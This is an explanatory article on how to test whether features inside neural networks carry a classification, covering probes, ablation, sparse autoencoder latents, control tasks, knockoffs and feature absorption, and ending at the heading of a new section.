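# Testing whether a learned feature inside a neural network reliably carries a classification

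## What does it mean for a learned feature to carry a classification?

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from many labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until most of its answers match the labels. To get from input to answer, the trained network computes many other quantities, some of which rise or fall with the class. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, often write that such a quantity "encodes" or "carries" the class. This can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that an outside observer could determine the class from the quantity, that the network's own answer depends on it, or that another network trained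 for the same task would also compute it.

### Layers, class scores and features

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and one position in the list is a unit, or neuron. At the end, the network computes a class score for each class. This score is usually a logit, a number that a fixed formula turns into a probability. Some studies instead use log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 2.2 means about 90%. The network's output is the class with the highest score. If there are only two classes, the output can instead depend on whether a single score exceeds a threshold.

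Here, a feature is anything measurable inside the network that varies with the input. The simplest case is a single unit. A network may also spread a property over many units, in which case a better feature is a direction in activation space, a weighted sum of activations with the same weights for every input. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from other examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, is also a feature. The whole activation vector at one region of an image is a feature too.

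Interactions between parts of the input are a less familiar kind of feature. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, give the example "he is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together push a network towards the meaning "beginner". The interaction is the part of the score that appears only when both words are present. With every other word masked, it equals the score with both words present, minus the score with only "green", minus the score with only "hand", plus the score with both masked. In their image example, eyes, nose and mouth jointly add to a face classifier's score for "face", and covering any of the three removes that joint contribution.

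### Five claims in one word

A class is decodable from a feature when a separate, simple classifier can predict the class from that feature. The classifier is usually a linear probe, which computes g(Wh + b) from the frozen activations h, where W and b are fitted to labelled examples and g turns the result into a prediction. High probe accuracy shows that the class is decodable, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it does not show that the model depends on the information. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it.

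Sufficiency and necessity describe how the network itself uses a feature. A feature is sufficient if the network still classifies correctly when an experimenter removes all the others. It is necessary if classification gets worse when the experimenter removes only that feature. The standard way to remove a feature is ablation, which replaces its value with zero, its average or some other fixed number.

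The same feature may raise a class score on one sample and lower it on another. Sign consistency is the share of samples on which the feature moves the score in its more common direction, so it ranges from 50% to 100%.

Finally, a claim that a feature is stable is informative only if it specifies what the feature is stable across. A feature may keep its activation pattern or its effect across some samples, datasets, layers, checkpoints (saved copies of the network from different moments of training) or separate training runs, but not others. Li and Zhang altered a bird-classification dataset so that every bird was blue and every background red. Networks trained on it were more likely to rely on colour alone. A colour feature in such a network could be decodable, sufficient and necessary on the altered pictures but of little use on ordinary photographs.

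People distinguished these claims before neural-network interpretability existed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace the distinction to neuroscience. They cite work on human vision in which experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. They argue for treating four questions as separate inferences, each with its own evidence: whether the information is there, whether it is used, what a given component does with it, and whether the account holds across conditions or training runs.

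### A toy classifier

A small example keeps the claims apart. Let the label y be 0 or 1, equally often. Inside the network, a, a′ and b all equal y on every sample. The quantity d is +1 or −1 at random, independently of y, and c is 1 on every sample. The network computes

score = a + a′ + 0.3·c·d

and answers 1 when the score exceeds 0.5. There are four equally likely cases, and the table gives the score in each, first for the untouched network and then after three ablations.

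| y | d | Untouched | a set to 0 | a and a′ set to 0 | a set to its mean, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The feature b predicts y perfectly, so a probe on b would reach 100% accuracy. But the formula for the score does not include b, so changing b cannot alter any answer.

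The feature a is sufficient because, when a′ and c are set to zero, the score equals y, which puts every sample on the right side of the threshold. Yet setting a to zero doesn't reduce accuracy, because a′ still raises the score of every sample with y = 1 to at least 0.7. Accuracy falls to 50% only when both a and a′ are set to zero, since the score then never exceeds 0.3 and the network always answers 0. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls this overdetermination, a term from philosophy, and warns that experiments which remove one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes this kind of redundancy as ubiquitous in biological and artificial networks.

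The last column shows that the result depends on the replacement value. Fixing a at its mean of 0.5 lowers accuracy to 75%, which makes a look necessary. However, the network has lost no information about y, because a′ still supplies all of it. Accuracy drops because the constant 0.5 raises the samples with y = 0 to the threshold, where d decides the answer. Mueller notes that researchers generally do not regard zero as a principled replacement except for features whose default value is zero, such as SAE latents. In this toy network, though, mean ablation gives the misleading result. A claim that a feature is or is not necessary should therefore specify the ablation used.

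Finally, c has the same value on every sample, so it carries no information about y (strictly, it is not a feature on these data, since only its effect varies). It adds 0.3 to the score when d is +1 and subtracts 0.3 when d is −1. Each case covers half the samples, so c's average contribution is zero and its sign consistency is 50%, the lowest possible value. Li and Zhang describe the same pattern, an interaction that raises the score on half the samples and lowers it on the rest, as the sign of low discrimination power.

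A failed necessity test is harder to interpret in a real network, where no known formula settles whether a feature carries the classification. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) built 18 classes of synthetic image, each combining a layout, a shape and a stroke style. They wrote separate tests for whether a linear classifier can find a concept in the network's output vector and whether erasing the concept reduces the answers that should depend on it to chance. The networks passed the first kind of test but failed the second. However, the erasure method removed only one linear direction, so traces of the concept may have survived, and Lovering and Pavlick leave open whether the answers causally depend on the concept.

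### Predicting, steering and mediating

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in language processing and concluded that an SAE's usefulness depends on the objective, the representation, the baseline for comparison, the available supervision and the method of intervention. They separate three claims that a study might make about a sentiment feature: that it predicts whether a review is positive, that editing it steers the model towards positive text, and that it mediates the model's own classification, meaning that the unedited model uses the feature to classify sentiment. Each claim needs a different test, and Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each one separately.

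| Claim about the feature | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its description is right | A label that fits a few chosen examples | The label predicts activation on new examples, positive and negative | The label also survives near-miss examples and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
| It predicts an outcome | Correlation in the training data | Held-out accuracy, set against a sensible baseline | Tests on other data, equal supervision for the baseline, checks for leakage and confounding |
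| It has a role in the model's computation | Joint activation, or poorly controlled changes in behaviour | A targeted edit has the effect that the account predicted | Counterfactual inputs, control of reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
| It controls output on a task | A handful of selected successes | Gains over a baseline, with side effects measured | Matched baselines and feature selection, plus tests of robustness and persistence |

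The entry on reconstruction error refers to a problem specific to SAEs, which reproduce the original activations only approximately. If an experimenter edits a latent and feeds the SAE's output back into the model, the model receives both the edit and the approximation error, and the error alone may change the answer. The experimenter can avoid this by adding only the difference the edit makes to the original activation.

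Even in the toy network, a feature can steer the output without mediating it. Fixing c at 10 instead of 1 changes the score to a + a′ + 3d. The network then answers 1 when d is +1 and 0 when d is −1, regardless of the label, even though c never changed an answer in the unedited network.

Lamsiyah and colleagues work through a subtler case, based on earlier research by Makelov and others. A model has three internal coordinates, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third coordinate. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero on both inputs. An experimenter then copies A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B, a procedure called activation patching. B becomes (1,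 1, 0) and its output rises to 1, the same as A's. The patch succeeds by the usual standard, but it leaves the third coordinate unchanged. It raises the output by using a difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which is a route the model does not use. The direction therefore tracks the input and can control the output, but it doesn't explain how the model tells A from B.

The gap between how well a feature predicts a classification and how much the model uses it varies from case to case. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the SAE latents most aligned with a true/false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the latents to which the model's own true/false answer was most sensitive. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top entries, though this was far above chance. Ablating latents that appeared in both rankings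 flipped 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for an equal number that appeared only in the probe ranking and 1.0% for random ones. The probe-only latents therefore still affected the model's answers, but less than the shared ones did. The result comes from a preprint and covers one probe on one model.

### Two senses of "intermediate"

"Intermediate" can describe a feature partway through the layers of a trained network or one that exists partway through training. A feature is transient if researchers can detect it at one layer or checkpoint but not at a later one.

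The layer where a property is easiest to decode need not be the layer where it affects the model's output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines a language model's estimate of its conversation partner's expertise. The estimate was easiest to decode at layer 8 but had no causal effect there. Injecting the same activation difference past the network's midpoint recovered most of the effect. The evidence comes from one model and 28 base conversations.

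In one image network, the layers where a probe read object counts well were not the layers where changing a vector changed the answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and keeps an activation vector for each, to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the vector of a patch containing an object, but replacing that vector with one from another image did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse, but the same kind of replacement could change the answer from one object to two. It did not transfer the exact count, since copying an object's vector from a four-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to two and never to four.

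A feature that doesn't directly affect the answer may also matter because it feeds one that does. An earlier analysis of Pythia 70M, a small language model, found an SAE latent in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a series. The analysis kept only features that influenced the output, so nothing appeared to feed this latent. Mueller repeated the search with the latent's own activation as the target and found a chain from detectors of particular numbers, through detectors of number sequences, to detectors of increasing sequences. Mueller labelled these latents by hand and presents the case as an anecdote, but it shows how a search limited to effects on the output can miss the features that a decisive feature is built from.

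A feature that is present at an early checkpoint and absent from the finished network plays no part in the finished network's answers, but a later feature may have formed only because the early one was there. Ablation in the finished network cannot test this, because the early feature is already gone. An experimenter would have to suppress the early feature during training and see whether the later one still appears.

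## Can the feature classify on its own?

The most direct way to test whether a feature identifies a class is to predict the label from that feature alone. This readout test needs only recorded activations and labels, so it is a natural first test, but it cannot show whether the network relies on the feature. A feature can also pass for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned, and most of the method consists of ruling out those reasons.

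### A threshold on one feature

The simplest readout predicts the class whenever the feature exceeds a threshold. Suppose an SAE latent fires (has a value above zero) on 90 of 100 positive examples and on 30 of 900 negative ones. Its recall, the share of positives on which it fires, is 90/100 = 0.90. Its precision, the share of its firings that fall on positives, is 90/120 = 0.75. Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.82. Its accuracy is (90 + 870)/1,000 = 96%.

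The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that always answers "negative" would be right 90% of the time. The latent makes 40 errors, compared with 100 for that classifier. How good the latent looks also depends on how many negatives the researcher collected. In the table below, only the number of negatives changes, and the latent always fires on 90% of the positives and one in thirty negatives.

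| Positives | Negatives | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 10 | 0.90 | 95.0% | 75% |
| 100 | 900 | 30 | 0.75 | 96.0% | 90% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 330 | 0.21 | 96.6% | 99% |

In the last row, the latent is less accurate than always giving the same answer, although the latent itself hasn't changed. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), by contrast, is 0.93 in every row. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it doesn't show that about four in five firings in the last row are false alarms.

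Precision and recall also help show what a feature responds to. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examined neurons in the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things, while low recall with high precision suggests something narrower. One neuron in the largest model fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

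These scores depend on which negatives the test includes. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the negatives were random words from elsewhere in the text. But titles made up less than half of the neuron's activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random words that they barely affected the score. Similarly, a feature that separates politicians' names from random words may respond to any person's name, because few random words are names.

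### Linear probes

A class may be readable only from many units together. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed fitting a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to each layer of an image network. Two groups in language processing independently introduced the same technique that year. For an image classifier, Wh + b gives one score per class, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The experimenter fits the probe so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, then measures its error on images not used for fitting.

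The result is easy to interpret, partly because fitting the probe doesn't change the network's own weights, so the probe measures the network as it is. The fitting problem is also convex, so it has no local optimum worse than the global one. A poor score is therefore unlikely to be an accident of optimisation.

A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can read the class from a layer, not how much information about the class the layer contains. Each layer is computed from the previous one, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the class than the original pixels do. Yet when Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers, because the network had rearranged the information into a form a linear classifier could use. They compare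 this to a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

This is also why the probe has to be simple. A sufficiently flexible classifier with enough data could learn the whole task from the pixels, so its success wouldn't be evidence about the layer. Even a linear probe can overfit if it has too many inputs. The first layers of Inception v3, another image network, produce a few million activations per image, so Alain and Bengio fitted those probes to a fixed random subset of the activations. For ResNet-50, they averaged each channel over the image.

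A probe on a whole layer tests the layer, not any single unit. With two classes, however, the probe's fitted weights define one direction in activation space, which is itself a feature. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains at least one direction from which the class can be decoded.

### Probes that may use only k features

In k-sparse probing, the experimenter chooses a small number, k, of a layer's neurons or latents, fits a linear classifier to those alone, tests it on held-out data, and repeats the procedure for different values of k. With k = 1, this is almost the same as the threshold test, except that the data determine both the feature and the threshold.

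Choosing the k features is difficult because a layer with 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion sets of three. Most methods therefore score each neuron separately, for example by the difference between its average activation on positives and on negatives, and keep the top k. Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. One starts with a larger probe and repeatedly drops the neurons with the smallest weights, refitting each time. The other finds the provably best set, but is practical only for small k. They applied these methods to more than 100 properties of text, including its language, parts of speech and facts about people.

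How the score changes with k is informative but can be ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. On the probing data, single neurons separated such compounds almost perfectly. On a much wider body of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three "social security" neurons again gave nearly perfect separation, because all three responded to "social security" but each responded to different unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by using overlapping sets of neurons for different properties.

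But a low score at k = 1 and a high score at k = 3 do not prove superposition. A property such as "living female footballer" might combine three neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing football. "Athlete" might be a union of neurons for particular sports. The experimenter can test for a union by checking whether only one of the neurons fires for each athlete, but this check doesn't work for a combination like the first example.

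Sparse probes can also miss features. In the toy classifier of the previous section, a, a′ and b all equal the label on every sample. A probe with k = 1 would use one of the three and reach 100% accuracy, but you couldn't tell from its score that the other two exist. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the chosen neurons and probing again until nothing predictive is left.

### Random labels, shuffled labels and untrained networks

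A high probe score may reflect what the probe learned during fitting rather than what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and recalling its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

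| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are indistinguishable by ordinary accuracy, but the second could learn arbitrary word–tag pairs almost as well as it learned grammar. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer made the part-of-speech probe more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, did not consistently improve selectivity.

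A control task can also change how two layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2% against 96.6%, but its selectivity was lower on the first, at 26.0 against 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to predict the part of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the reasoning behind control tasks. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper argues that a representation may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. A language model's activations contain the identity of the word, and a random tag is a fixed function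 of that identity. Low selectivity therefore shows only that memorisation could explain the score.

Shuffling the labels among examples is a stricter control, because it leaves no rule to learn. A probe fitted to shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on held-out data. If it does, the evaluation has a flaw, such as the same example appearing in both the training and test data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran this check on small networks that track a changing state, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It shuffled whole sequences of labels ten times, across three training runs. The control probes' accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of what position in the sequence alone would give. The real probes reached at least 99.97% on the odd/even task and on a task with nested brackets. Their lowest accuracy was 93.83%, on a task about reordering three objects.

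Shuffling all the labels can be too weak a control if an irrelevant variable predicts the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an activation vector from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Vectors from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. Shuffling labels only among vectors at the same position preserves the link between position and success but breaks every other link. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.284 on one language model and 0.263 on another. The same approach works for any known confounder, such as sentence length or image brightness.

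Neither kind of relabelling can show whether training produced the feature, since random weights can also preserve or rearrange information in the input. An untrained network is the appropriate control. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before any training and found that its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word-level vectors through an untrained network and still got 96.3% on parts of speech, compared with 96.6% from the trained second layer. But selectivity on the untrained network was only 20.6, so the two scores may well have different sources.

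*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to SAEs. Heap and colleagues fitted SAEs to trained Pythia models and to copies with random weights. Another language model described what each latent responded to, then used that description to judge which words the latent would fire on. For the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random weights. The gap was wider for small models. When they replaced the input with fresh random noise for each word, scores fell to near chance.

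This experiment tested descriptions of latents, not the decoding of a class, but it matters for readout tests because a latent with an accurate label such as "fires on the word *bank*" may exist in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, whereas those in the trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. Decoding a class that depends on one word in the input is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, and the untrained control matters most for such classes.

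### The best of thousands

A feature picked from a large collection for its high score will look better than it is. Suppose 10,000 features each fire at random on half of all inputs, and a researcher tests them on 100 labelled examples, half of them positive. Each feature will agree with the labels on about 50 examples, give or take 5. The best of the 10,000 will typically agree on about 69, which looks like a modest but real classifier, but its expected score on another 100 examples is still 50. More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 examples, the best random feature would still agree with the labels on about 56% of them.

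The standard solution is to choose the feature, its sign and its threshold on one sample and report the score from another. If the researcher compares several finished candidates on the second sample and reports the best one's score, the same bias returns on a smaller scale, so the researcher needs a third sample.

Another approach measures how much separation noise produces. Gimenez-Abalos, Vilalta and colleagues (2019) did this for image networks in *Feature discriminativity estimation in CNNs for transfer learning*. For each feature and class, they calculated the signed Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap, at any threshold, between the share of the class's images above the threshold and the share of all other images above it. The distance is positive if the feature is unusually active on the class and negative if it is unusually quiet. For the latent in the first example,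 it would be 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87. They then repeated the calculation with random sets of images instead of real classes and set the cutoff where the real and random distances differed most.

The cutoff depended heavily on sample size. A positive distance had to exceed about 0.12 to count as signal with 100 images per class, and 0.32 with 10 images per class, so a distance of 0.2 could be informative in one dataset but not in another. Across 21 image tasks, the formula a + b/ln(n), where n is the average number of images per class and a and b are fitted constants, accounted for over 90% of the variation in the cutoffs. Because the cutoff separates typical signal from typical noise, a researcher who looks only at the most extreme of thousands of features could still mistake noise for signal.

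### Knockoffs

Researchers often want to find every feature related to the class, not just the best one. If they tested 32,768 latents at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 would pass even if none were related to the label. Researchers therefore commonly try to control the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among everything selected. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called Model-X knockoffs to control this rate when selecting SAE latents.

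The method pairs each feature with a synthetic one, its knockoff, that resembles it statistically but has no connection of its own to the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it is clearly more useful than its knockoff. The procedure has five steps.

1. Record the features on labelled examples. Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences, labelled positive or negative, and the latents of an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Of 32,768 latents, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation.
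2. Generate the knockoffs without looking at the labels. For a single feature x with mean 0 and variance 1, the formula is x̃ = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²)·u, where u is random noise and s lies between 0 and 1. The knockoff has the same variance as x and a correlation of 1 − s with it. The version for many features also reproduces the correlations between them, so that exchanging any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged.
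3. Fit one classifier to all the features and knockoffs together. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero.
4. For each feature j, calculate W_j, the absolute weight of the feature minus the absolute weight of its knockoff.
5. Select the features whose W is at least τ, where τ is the smallest threshold t that satisfies (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q. Here q is the target false discovery rate.

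The last step works because a feature with no relation to the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it, so the number of features far below zero is an estimate of how many useless ones are equally far above it. If 30 features reach the threshold on the positive side and 2 on the negative side, the ratio is (2 + 1)/30 = 0.10, which just meets a target of q = 0.1. With 3 on the negative side, the ratio would be (3 + 1)/30, and the threshold would have to rise.

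With q = 0.1, Enkhbayar obtained τ = 0.158 and selected 129 of the 512 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or lower. The top selected latent fired on 74% of sentences and the third on only 5%, so firing frequency alone would have been a poor guide for selecting latents.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of these latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlation. The second conclusion isn't justified, because the method limits false discoveries but not the number of real features it misses. It also tests whether a feature adds anything beyond the other features, so two identical latents that both predicted the label perfectly could both fail, as a and a′ would in the toy classifier. Strong correlation between latents also makes misses more likely, because it forces s towards zero, which makes the knockoffs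 near-copies of the originals.

The guarantee is only approximate here because the formula assumes that the features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, while SAE latents are zero on many inputs and never negative. A Gaussian knockoff can therefore be told apart from the latent it imitates. Enkhbayar also reports that the average W of selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of W among rejected ones, but he selected the latents by their W, so a large gap was unavoidable. He treats the latents with the most negative W as misleading features, but under this method, useless features should fall on both sides of zero. His classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data. The experiment covers only one small model, one layer and one random seed. It would need to be repeated on held-out reviews, with knockoffs suited to sparse data, before anyone relied on the figure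 of 129.

### SAE latents against ordinary probes

If SAE latents correspond to the concepts a network uses, a classifier built on a few of them should need less data and make fewer mistakes than one built on raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 two-class datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, judging whether one sentence follows logically from another and identifying basketball players by name. The main experiments used activations from layer 20 of the language model Gemma-2-9B, taken at the last word or word fragment of each text.

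Kantamneni and colleagues built each SAE probe by fitting a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five methods that use the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods who picks whichever does best on validation data and then uses it on unseen test data. This avoids the selection problem that would come from comparing many SAE probes with many baselines and reporting the best. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the quiver raised the test score. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes slightly lowered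 the average AUC.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes in harder conditions, where the probes might be expected to do better. Adding SAE probes produced no meaningful average gain when they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 or the share of positives from 5% to 95%. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because validation labels are then unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better. SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression on data that differed from the training data.

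Bricken and others had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, which the choice of baseline may partly explain. When an SAE probe used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, it beat baselines that used only the last word on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2% for an SAE probe that also used only the last word. The share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns which words to weight most heavily.

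These results show that current SAE latents are not generally better inputs for a classifier, but the latents may still be meaningful. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of the model's own concepts might give only a small advantage over ordinary probing.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about the latents in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained some SAEs normally and others with an important component fixed at random values or kept close to them. For each concept, such as a profession, a programming language or a news topic, they chose the single best latent and measured how well it classified. The normal SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.72 and the randomised ones 0.69, where guessing would give 0.50. In one comparison, randomly fixing the directions that latents write back into the network made no difference, with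 both versions scoring 0.70. Randomly fixing the directions that determine when each latent fires lowered the score only to 0.65.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents. Their main SAEs had 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 dimensions, and among so many directions some will lie close to almost any concept that the layer represents. This problem is separate from the selection problem, and testing on fresh data does not solve it. The chosen direction may separate the classes on new examples because the layer contains the information, even if the direction is not a unit discovered through SAE training. A useful comparison for any latent is therefore the best direction from an equally large random set, chosen on the same training data.

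### Latents that miss some of their instances

A latent that seems to match a concept exactly may still fail to fire on some instances of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports an example from an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent fires on words that begin with S and has an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier for them. It does not fire on "short", although a linear probe on the same activations classifies that word correctly. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

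The second latent also carries the missing information. Its direction overlaps with the probe's direction for initial S only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other words. It therefore contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. A latent for a specific case takes over part of a more general concept, and the general latent stays at zero for that case.

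The SAE's training objective causes this because it rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity in the latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to two perpendicular directions of length 1, both present whenever the word is "short". Two separate latents need 1 + 1 = 2 units of activity to represent them. A single latent that points along their sum can reconstruct the same vector with √2, or about 1.41 units. Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can use the single latent every time the word occurs, which reduces the penalty without losing any accuracy.

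Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one. They then let feature 1 occur on 5% of inputs, but only together with feature 0, which occurred on 25%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. As a classifier for feature 0, it would have perfect precision but a recall of 20/25, or 0.80.

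An overall score can hide such errors because they are not spread evenly. If the test data contain few instances of "short", the latent's complete failure on that word barely changes its F1. The same would be true of a latent for deceptive text, the sort of application Chanin and colleagues worry about, if it failed to activate on one rare kind of deception. Evaluators should therefore measure recall for each subgroup and examine individual misses.

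Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which two latents divide a concept in a recognisable way. In another SAE, for example, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and a second on words starting with a capital "L". Splitting is easy to detect with a k-sparse probe, because the probe's F1 jumps when k goes from 1 to 2. Absorption can scatter the exceptions over many word-specific latents, none of which improves the score much by itself.

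Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the size of the SAE or the number of latents active at once did not eliminate it. None of the SAEs matched the linear probe. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active latents, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

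### Concepts that nobody has labelled

All of these comparisons start from a concept the researcher has already named and labelled, which is where an ordinary probe is strongest. An SAE needs no labels, so SAEs can reasonably be defended as a way to find concepts nobody had thought to look for. Two cases from Kantamneni and colleagues show how this can happen.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated the human from the AI-written texts in a dataset with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then checked how the texts ended. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without detecting anything about AI writing. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent had an AUC of 0.76 and seemed to respond to bad grammar. Many of the sentences it fired on that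 were labelled grammatical were actually ungrammatical. The majority vote of three large language models differed from the label on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote more often than a logistic regression on the raw activations did.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues later found both faults using logistic regression too, by looking at the sentences where its predictions differed from the labels and the words that activated it most. SAEs still have a practical advantage, since searchable collections of latents with ready-made descriptions already exist. They also have a theoretical advantage, because an SAE can offer several separate candidates for the same label, while an ordinary probe yields one direction per label.

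A latent's automatic description can be wrong. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Another latent, described as responding to strings of numbers, distinguished Obama-era headlines from others with an AUC of 0.782, probably because of some quirk of the dataset. A concept suggested by a latent is a hypothesis, and testing it requires newly labelled examples that were not used to find the latent.

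## At which layer does a feature begin to identify the class?

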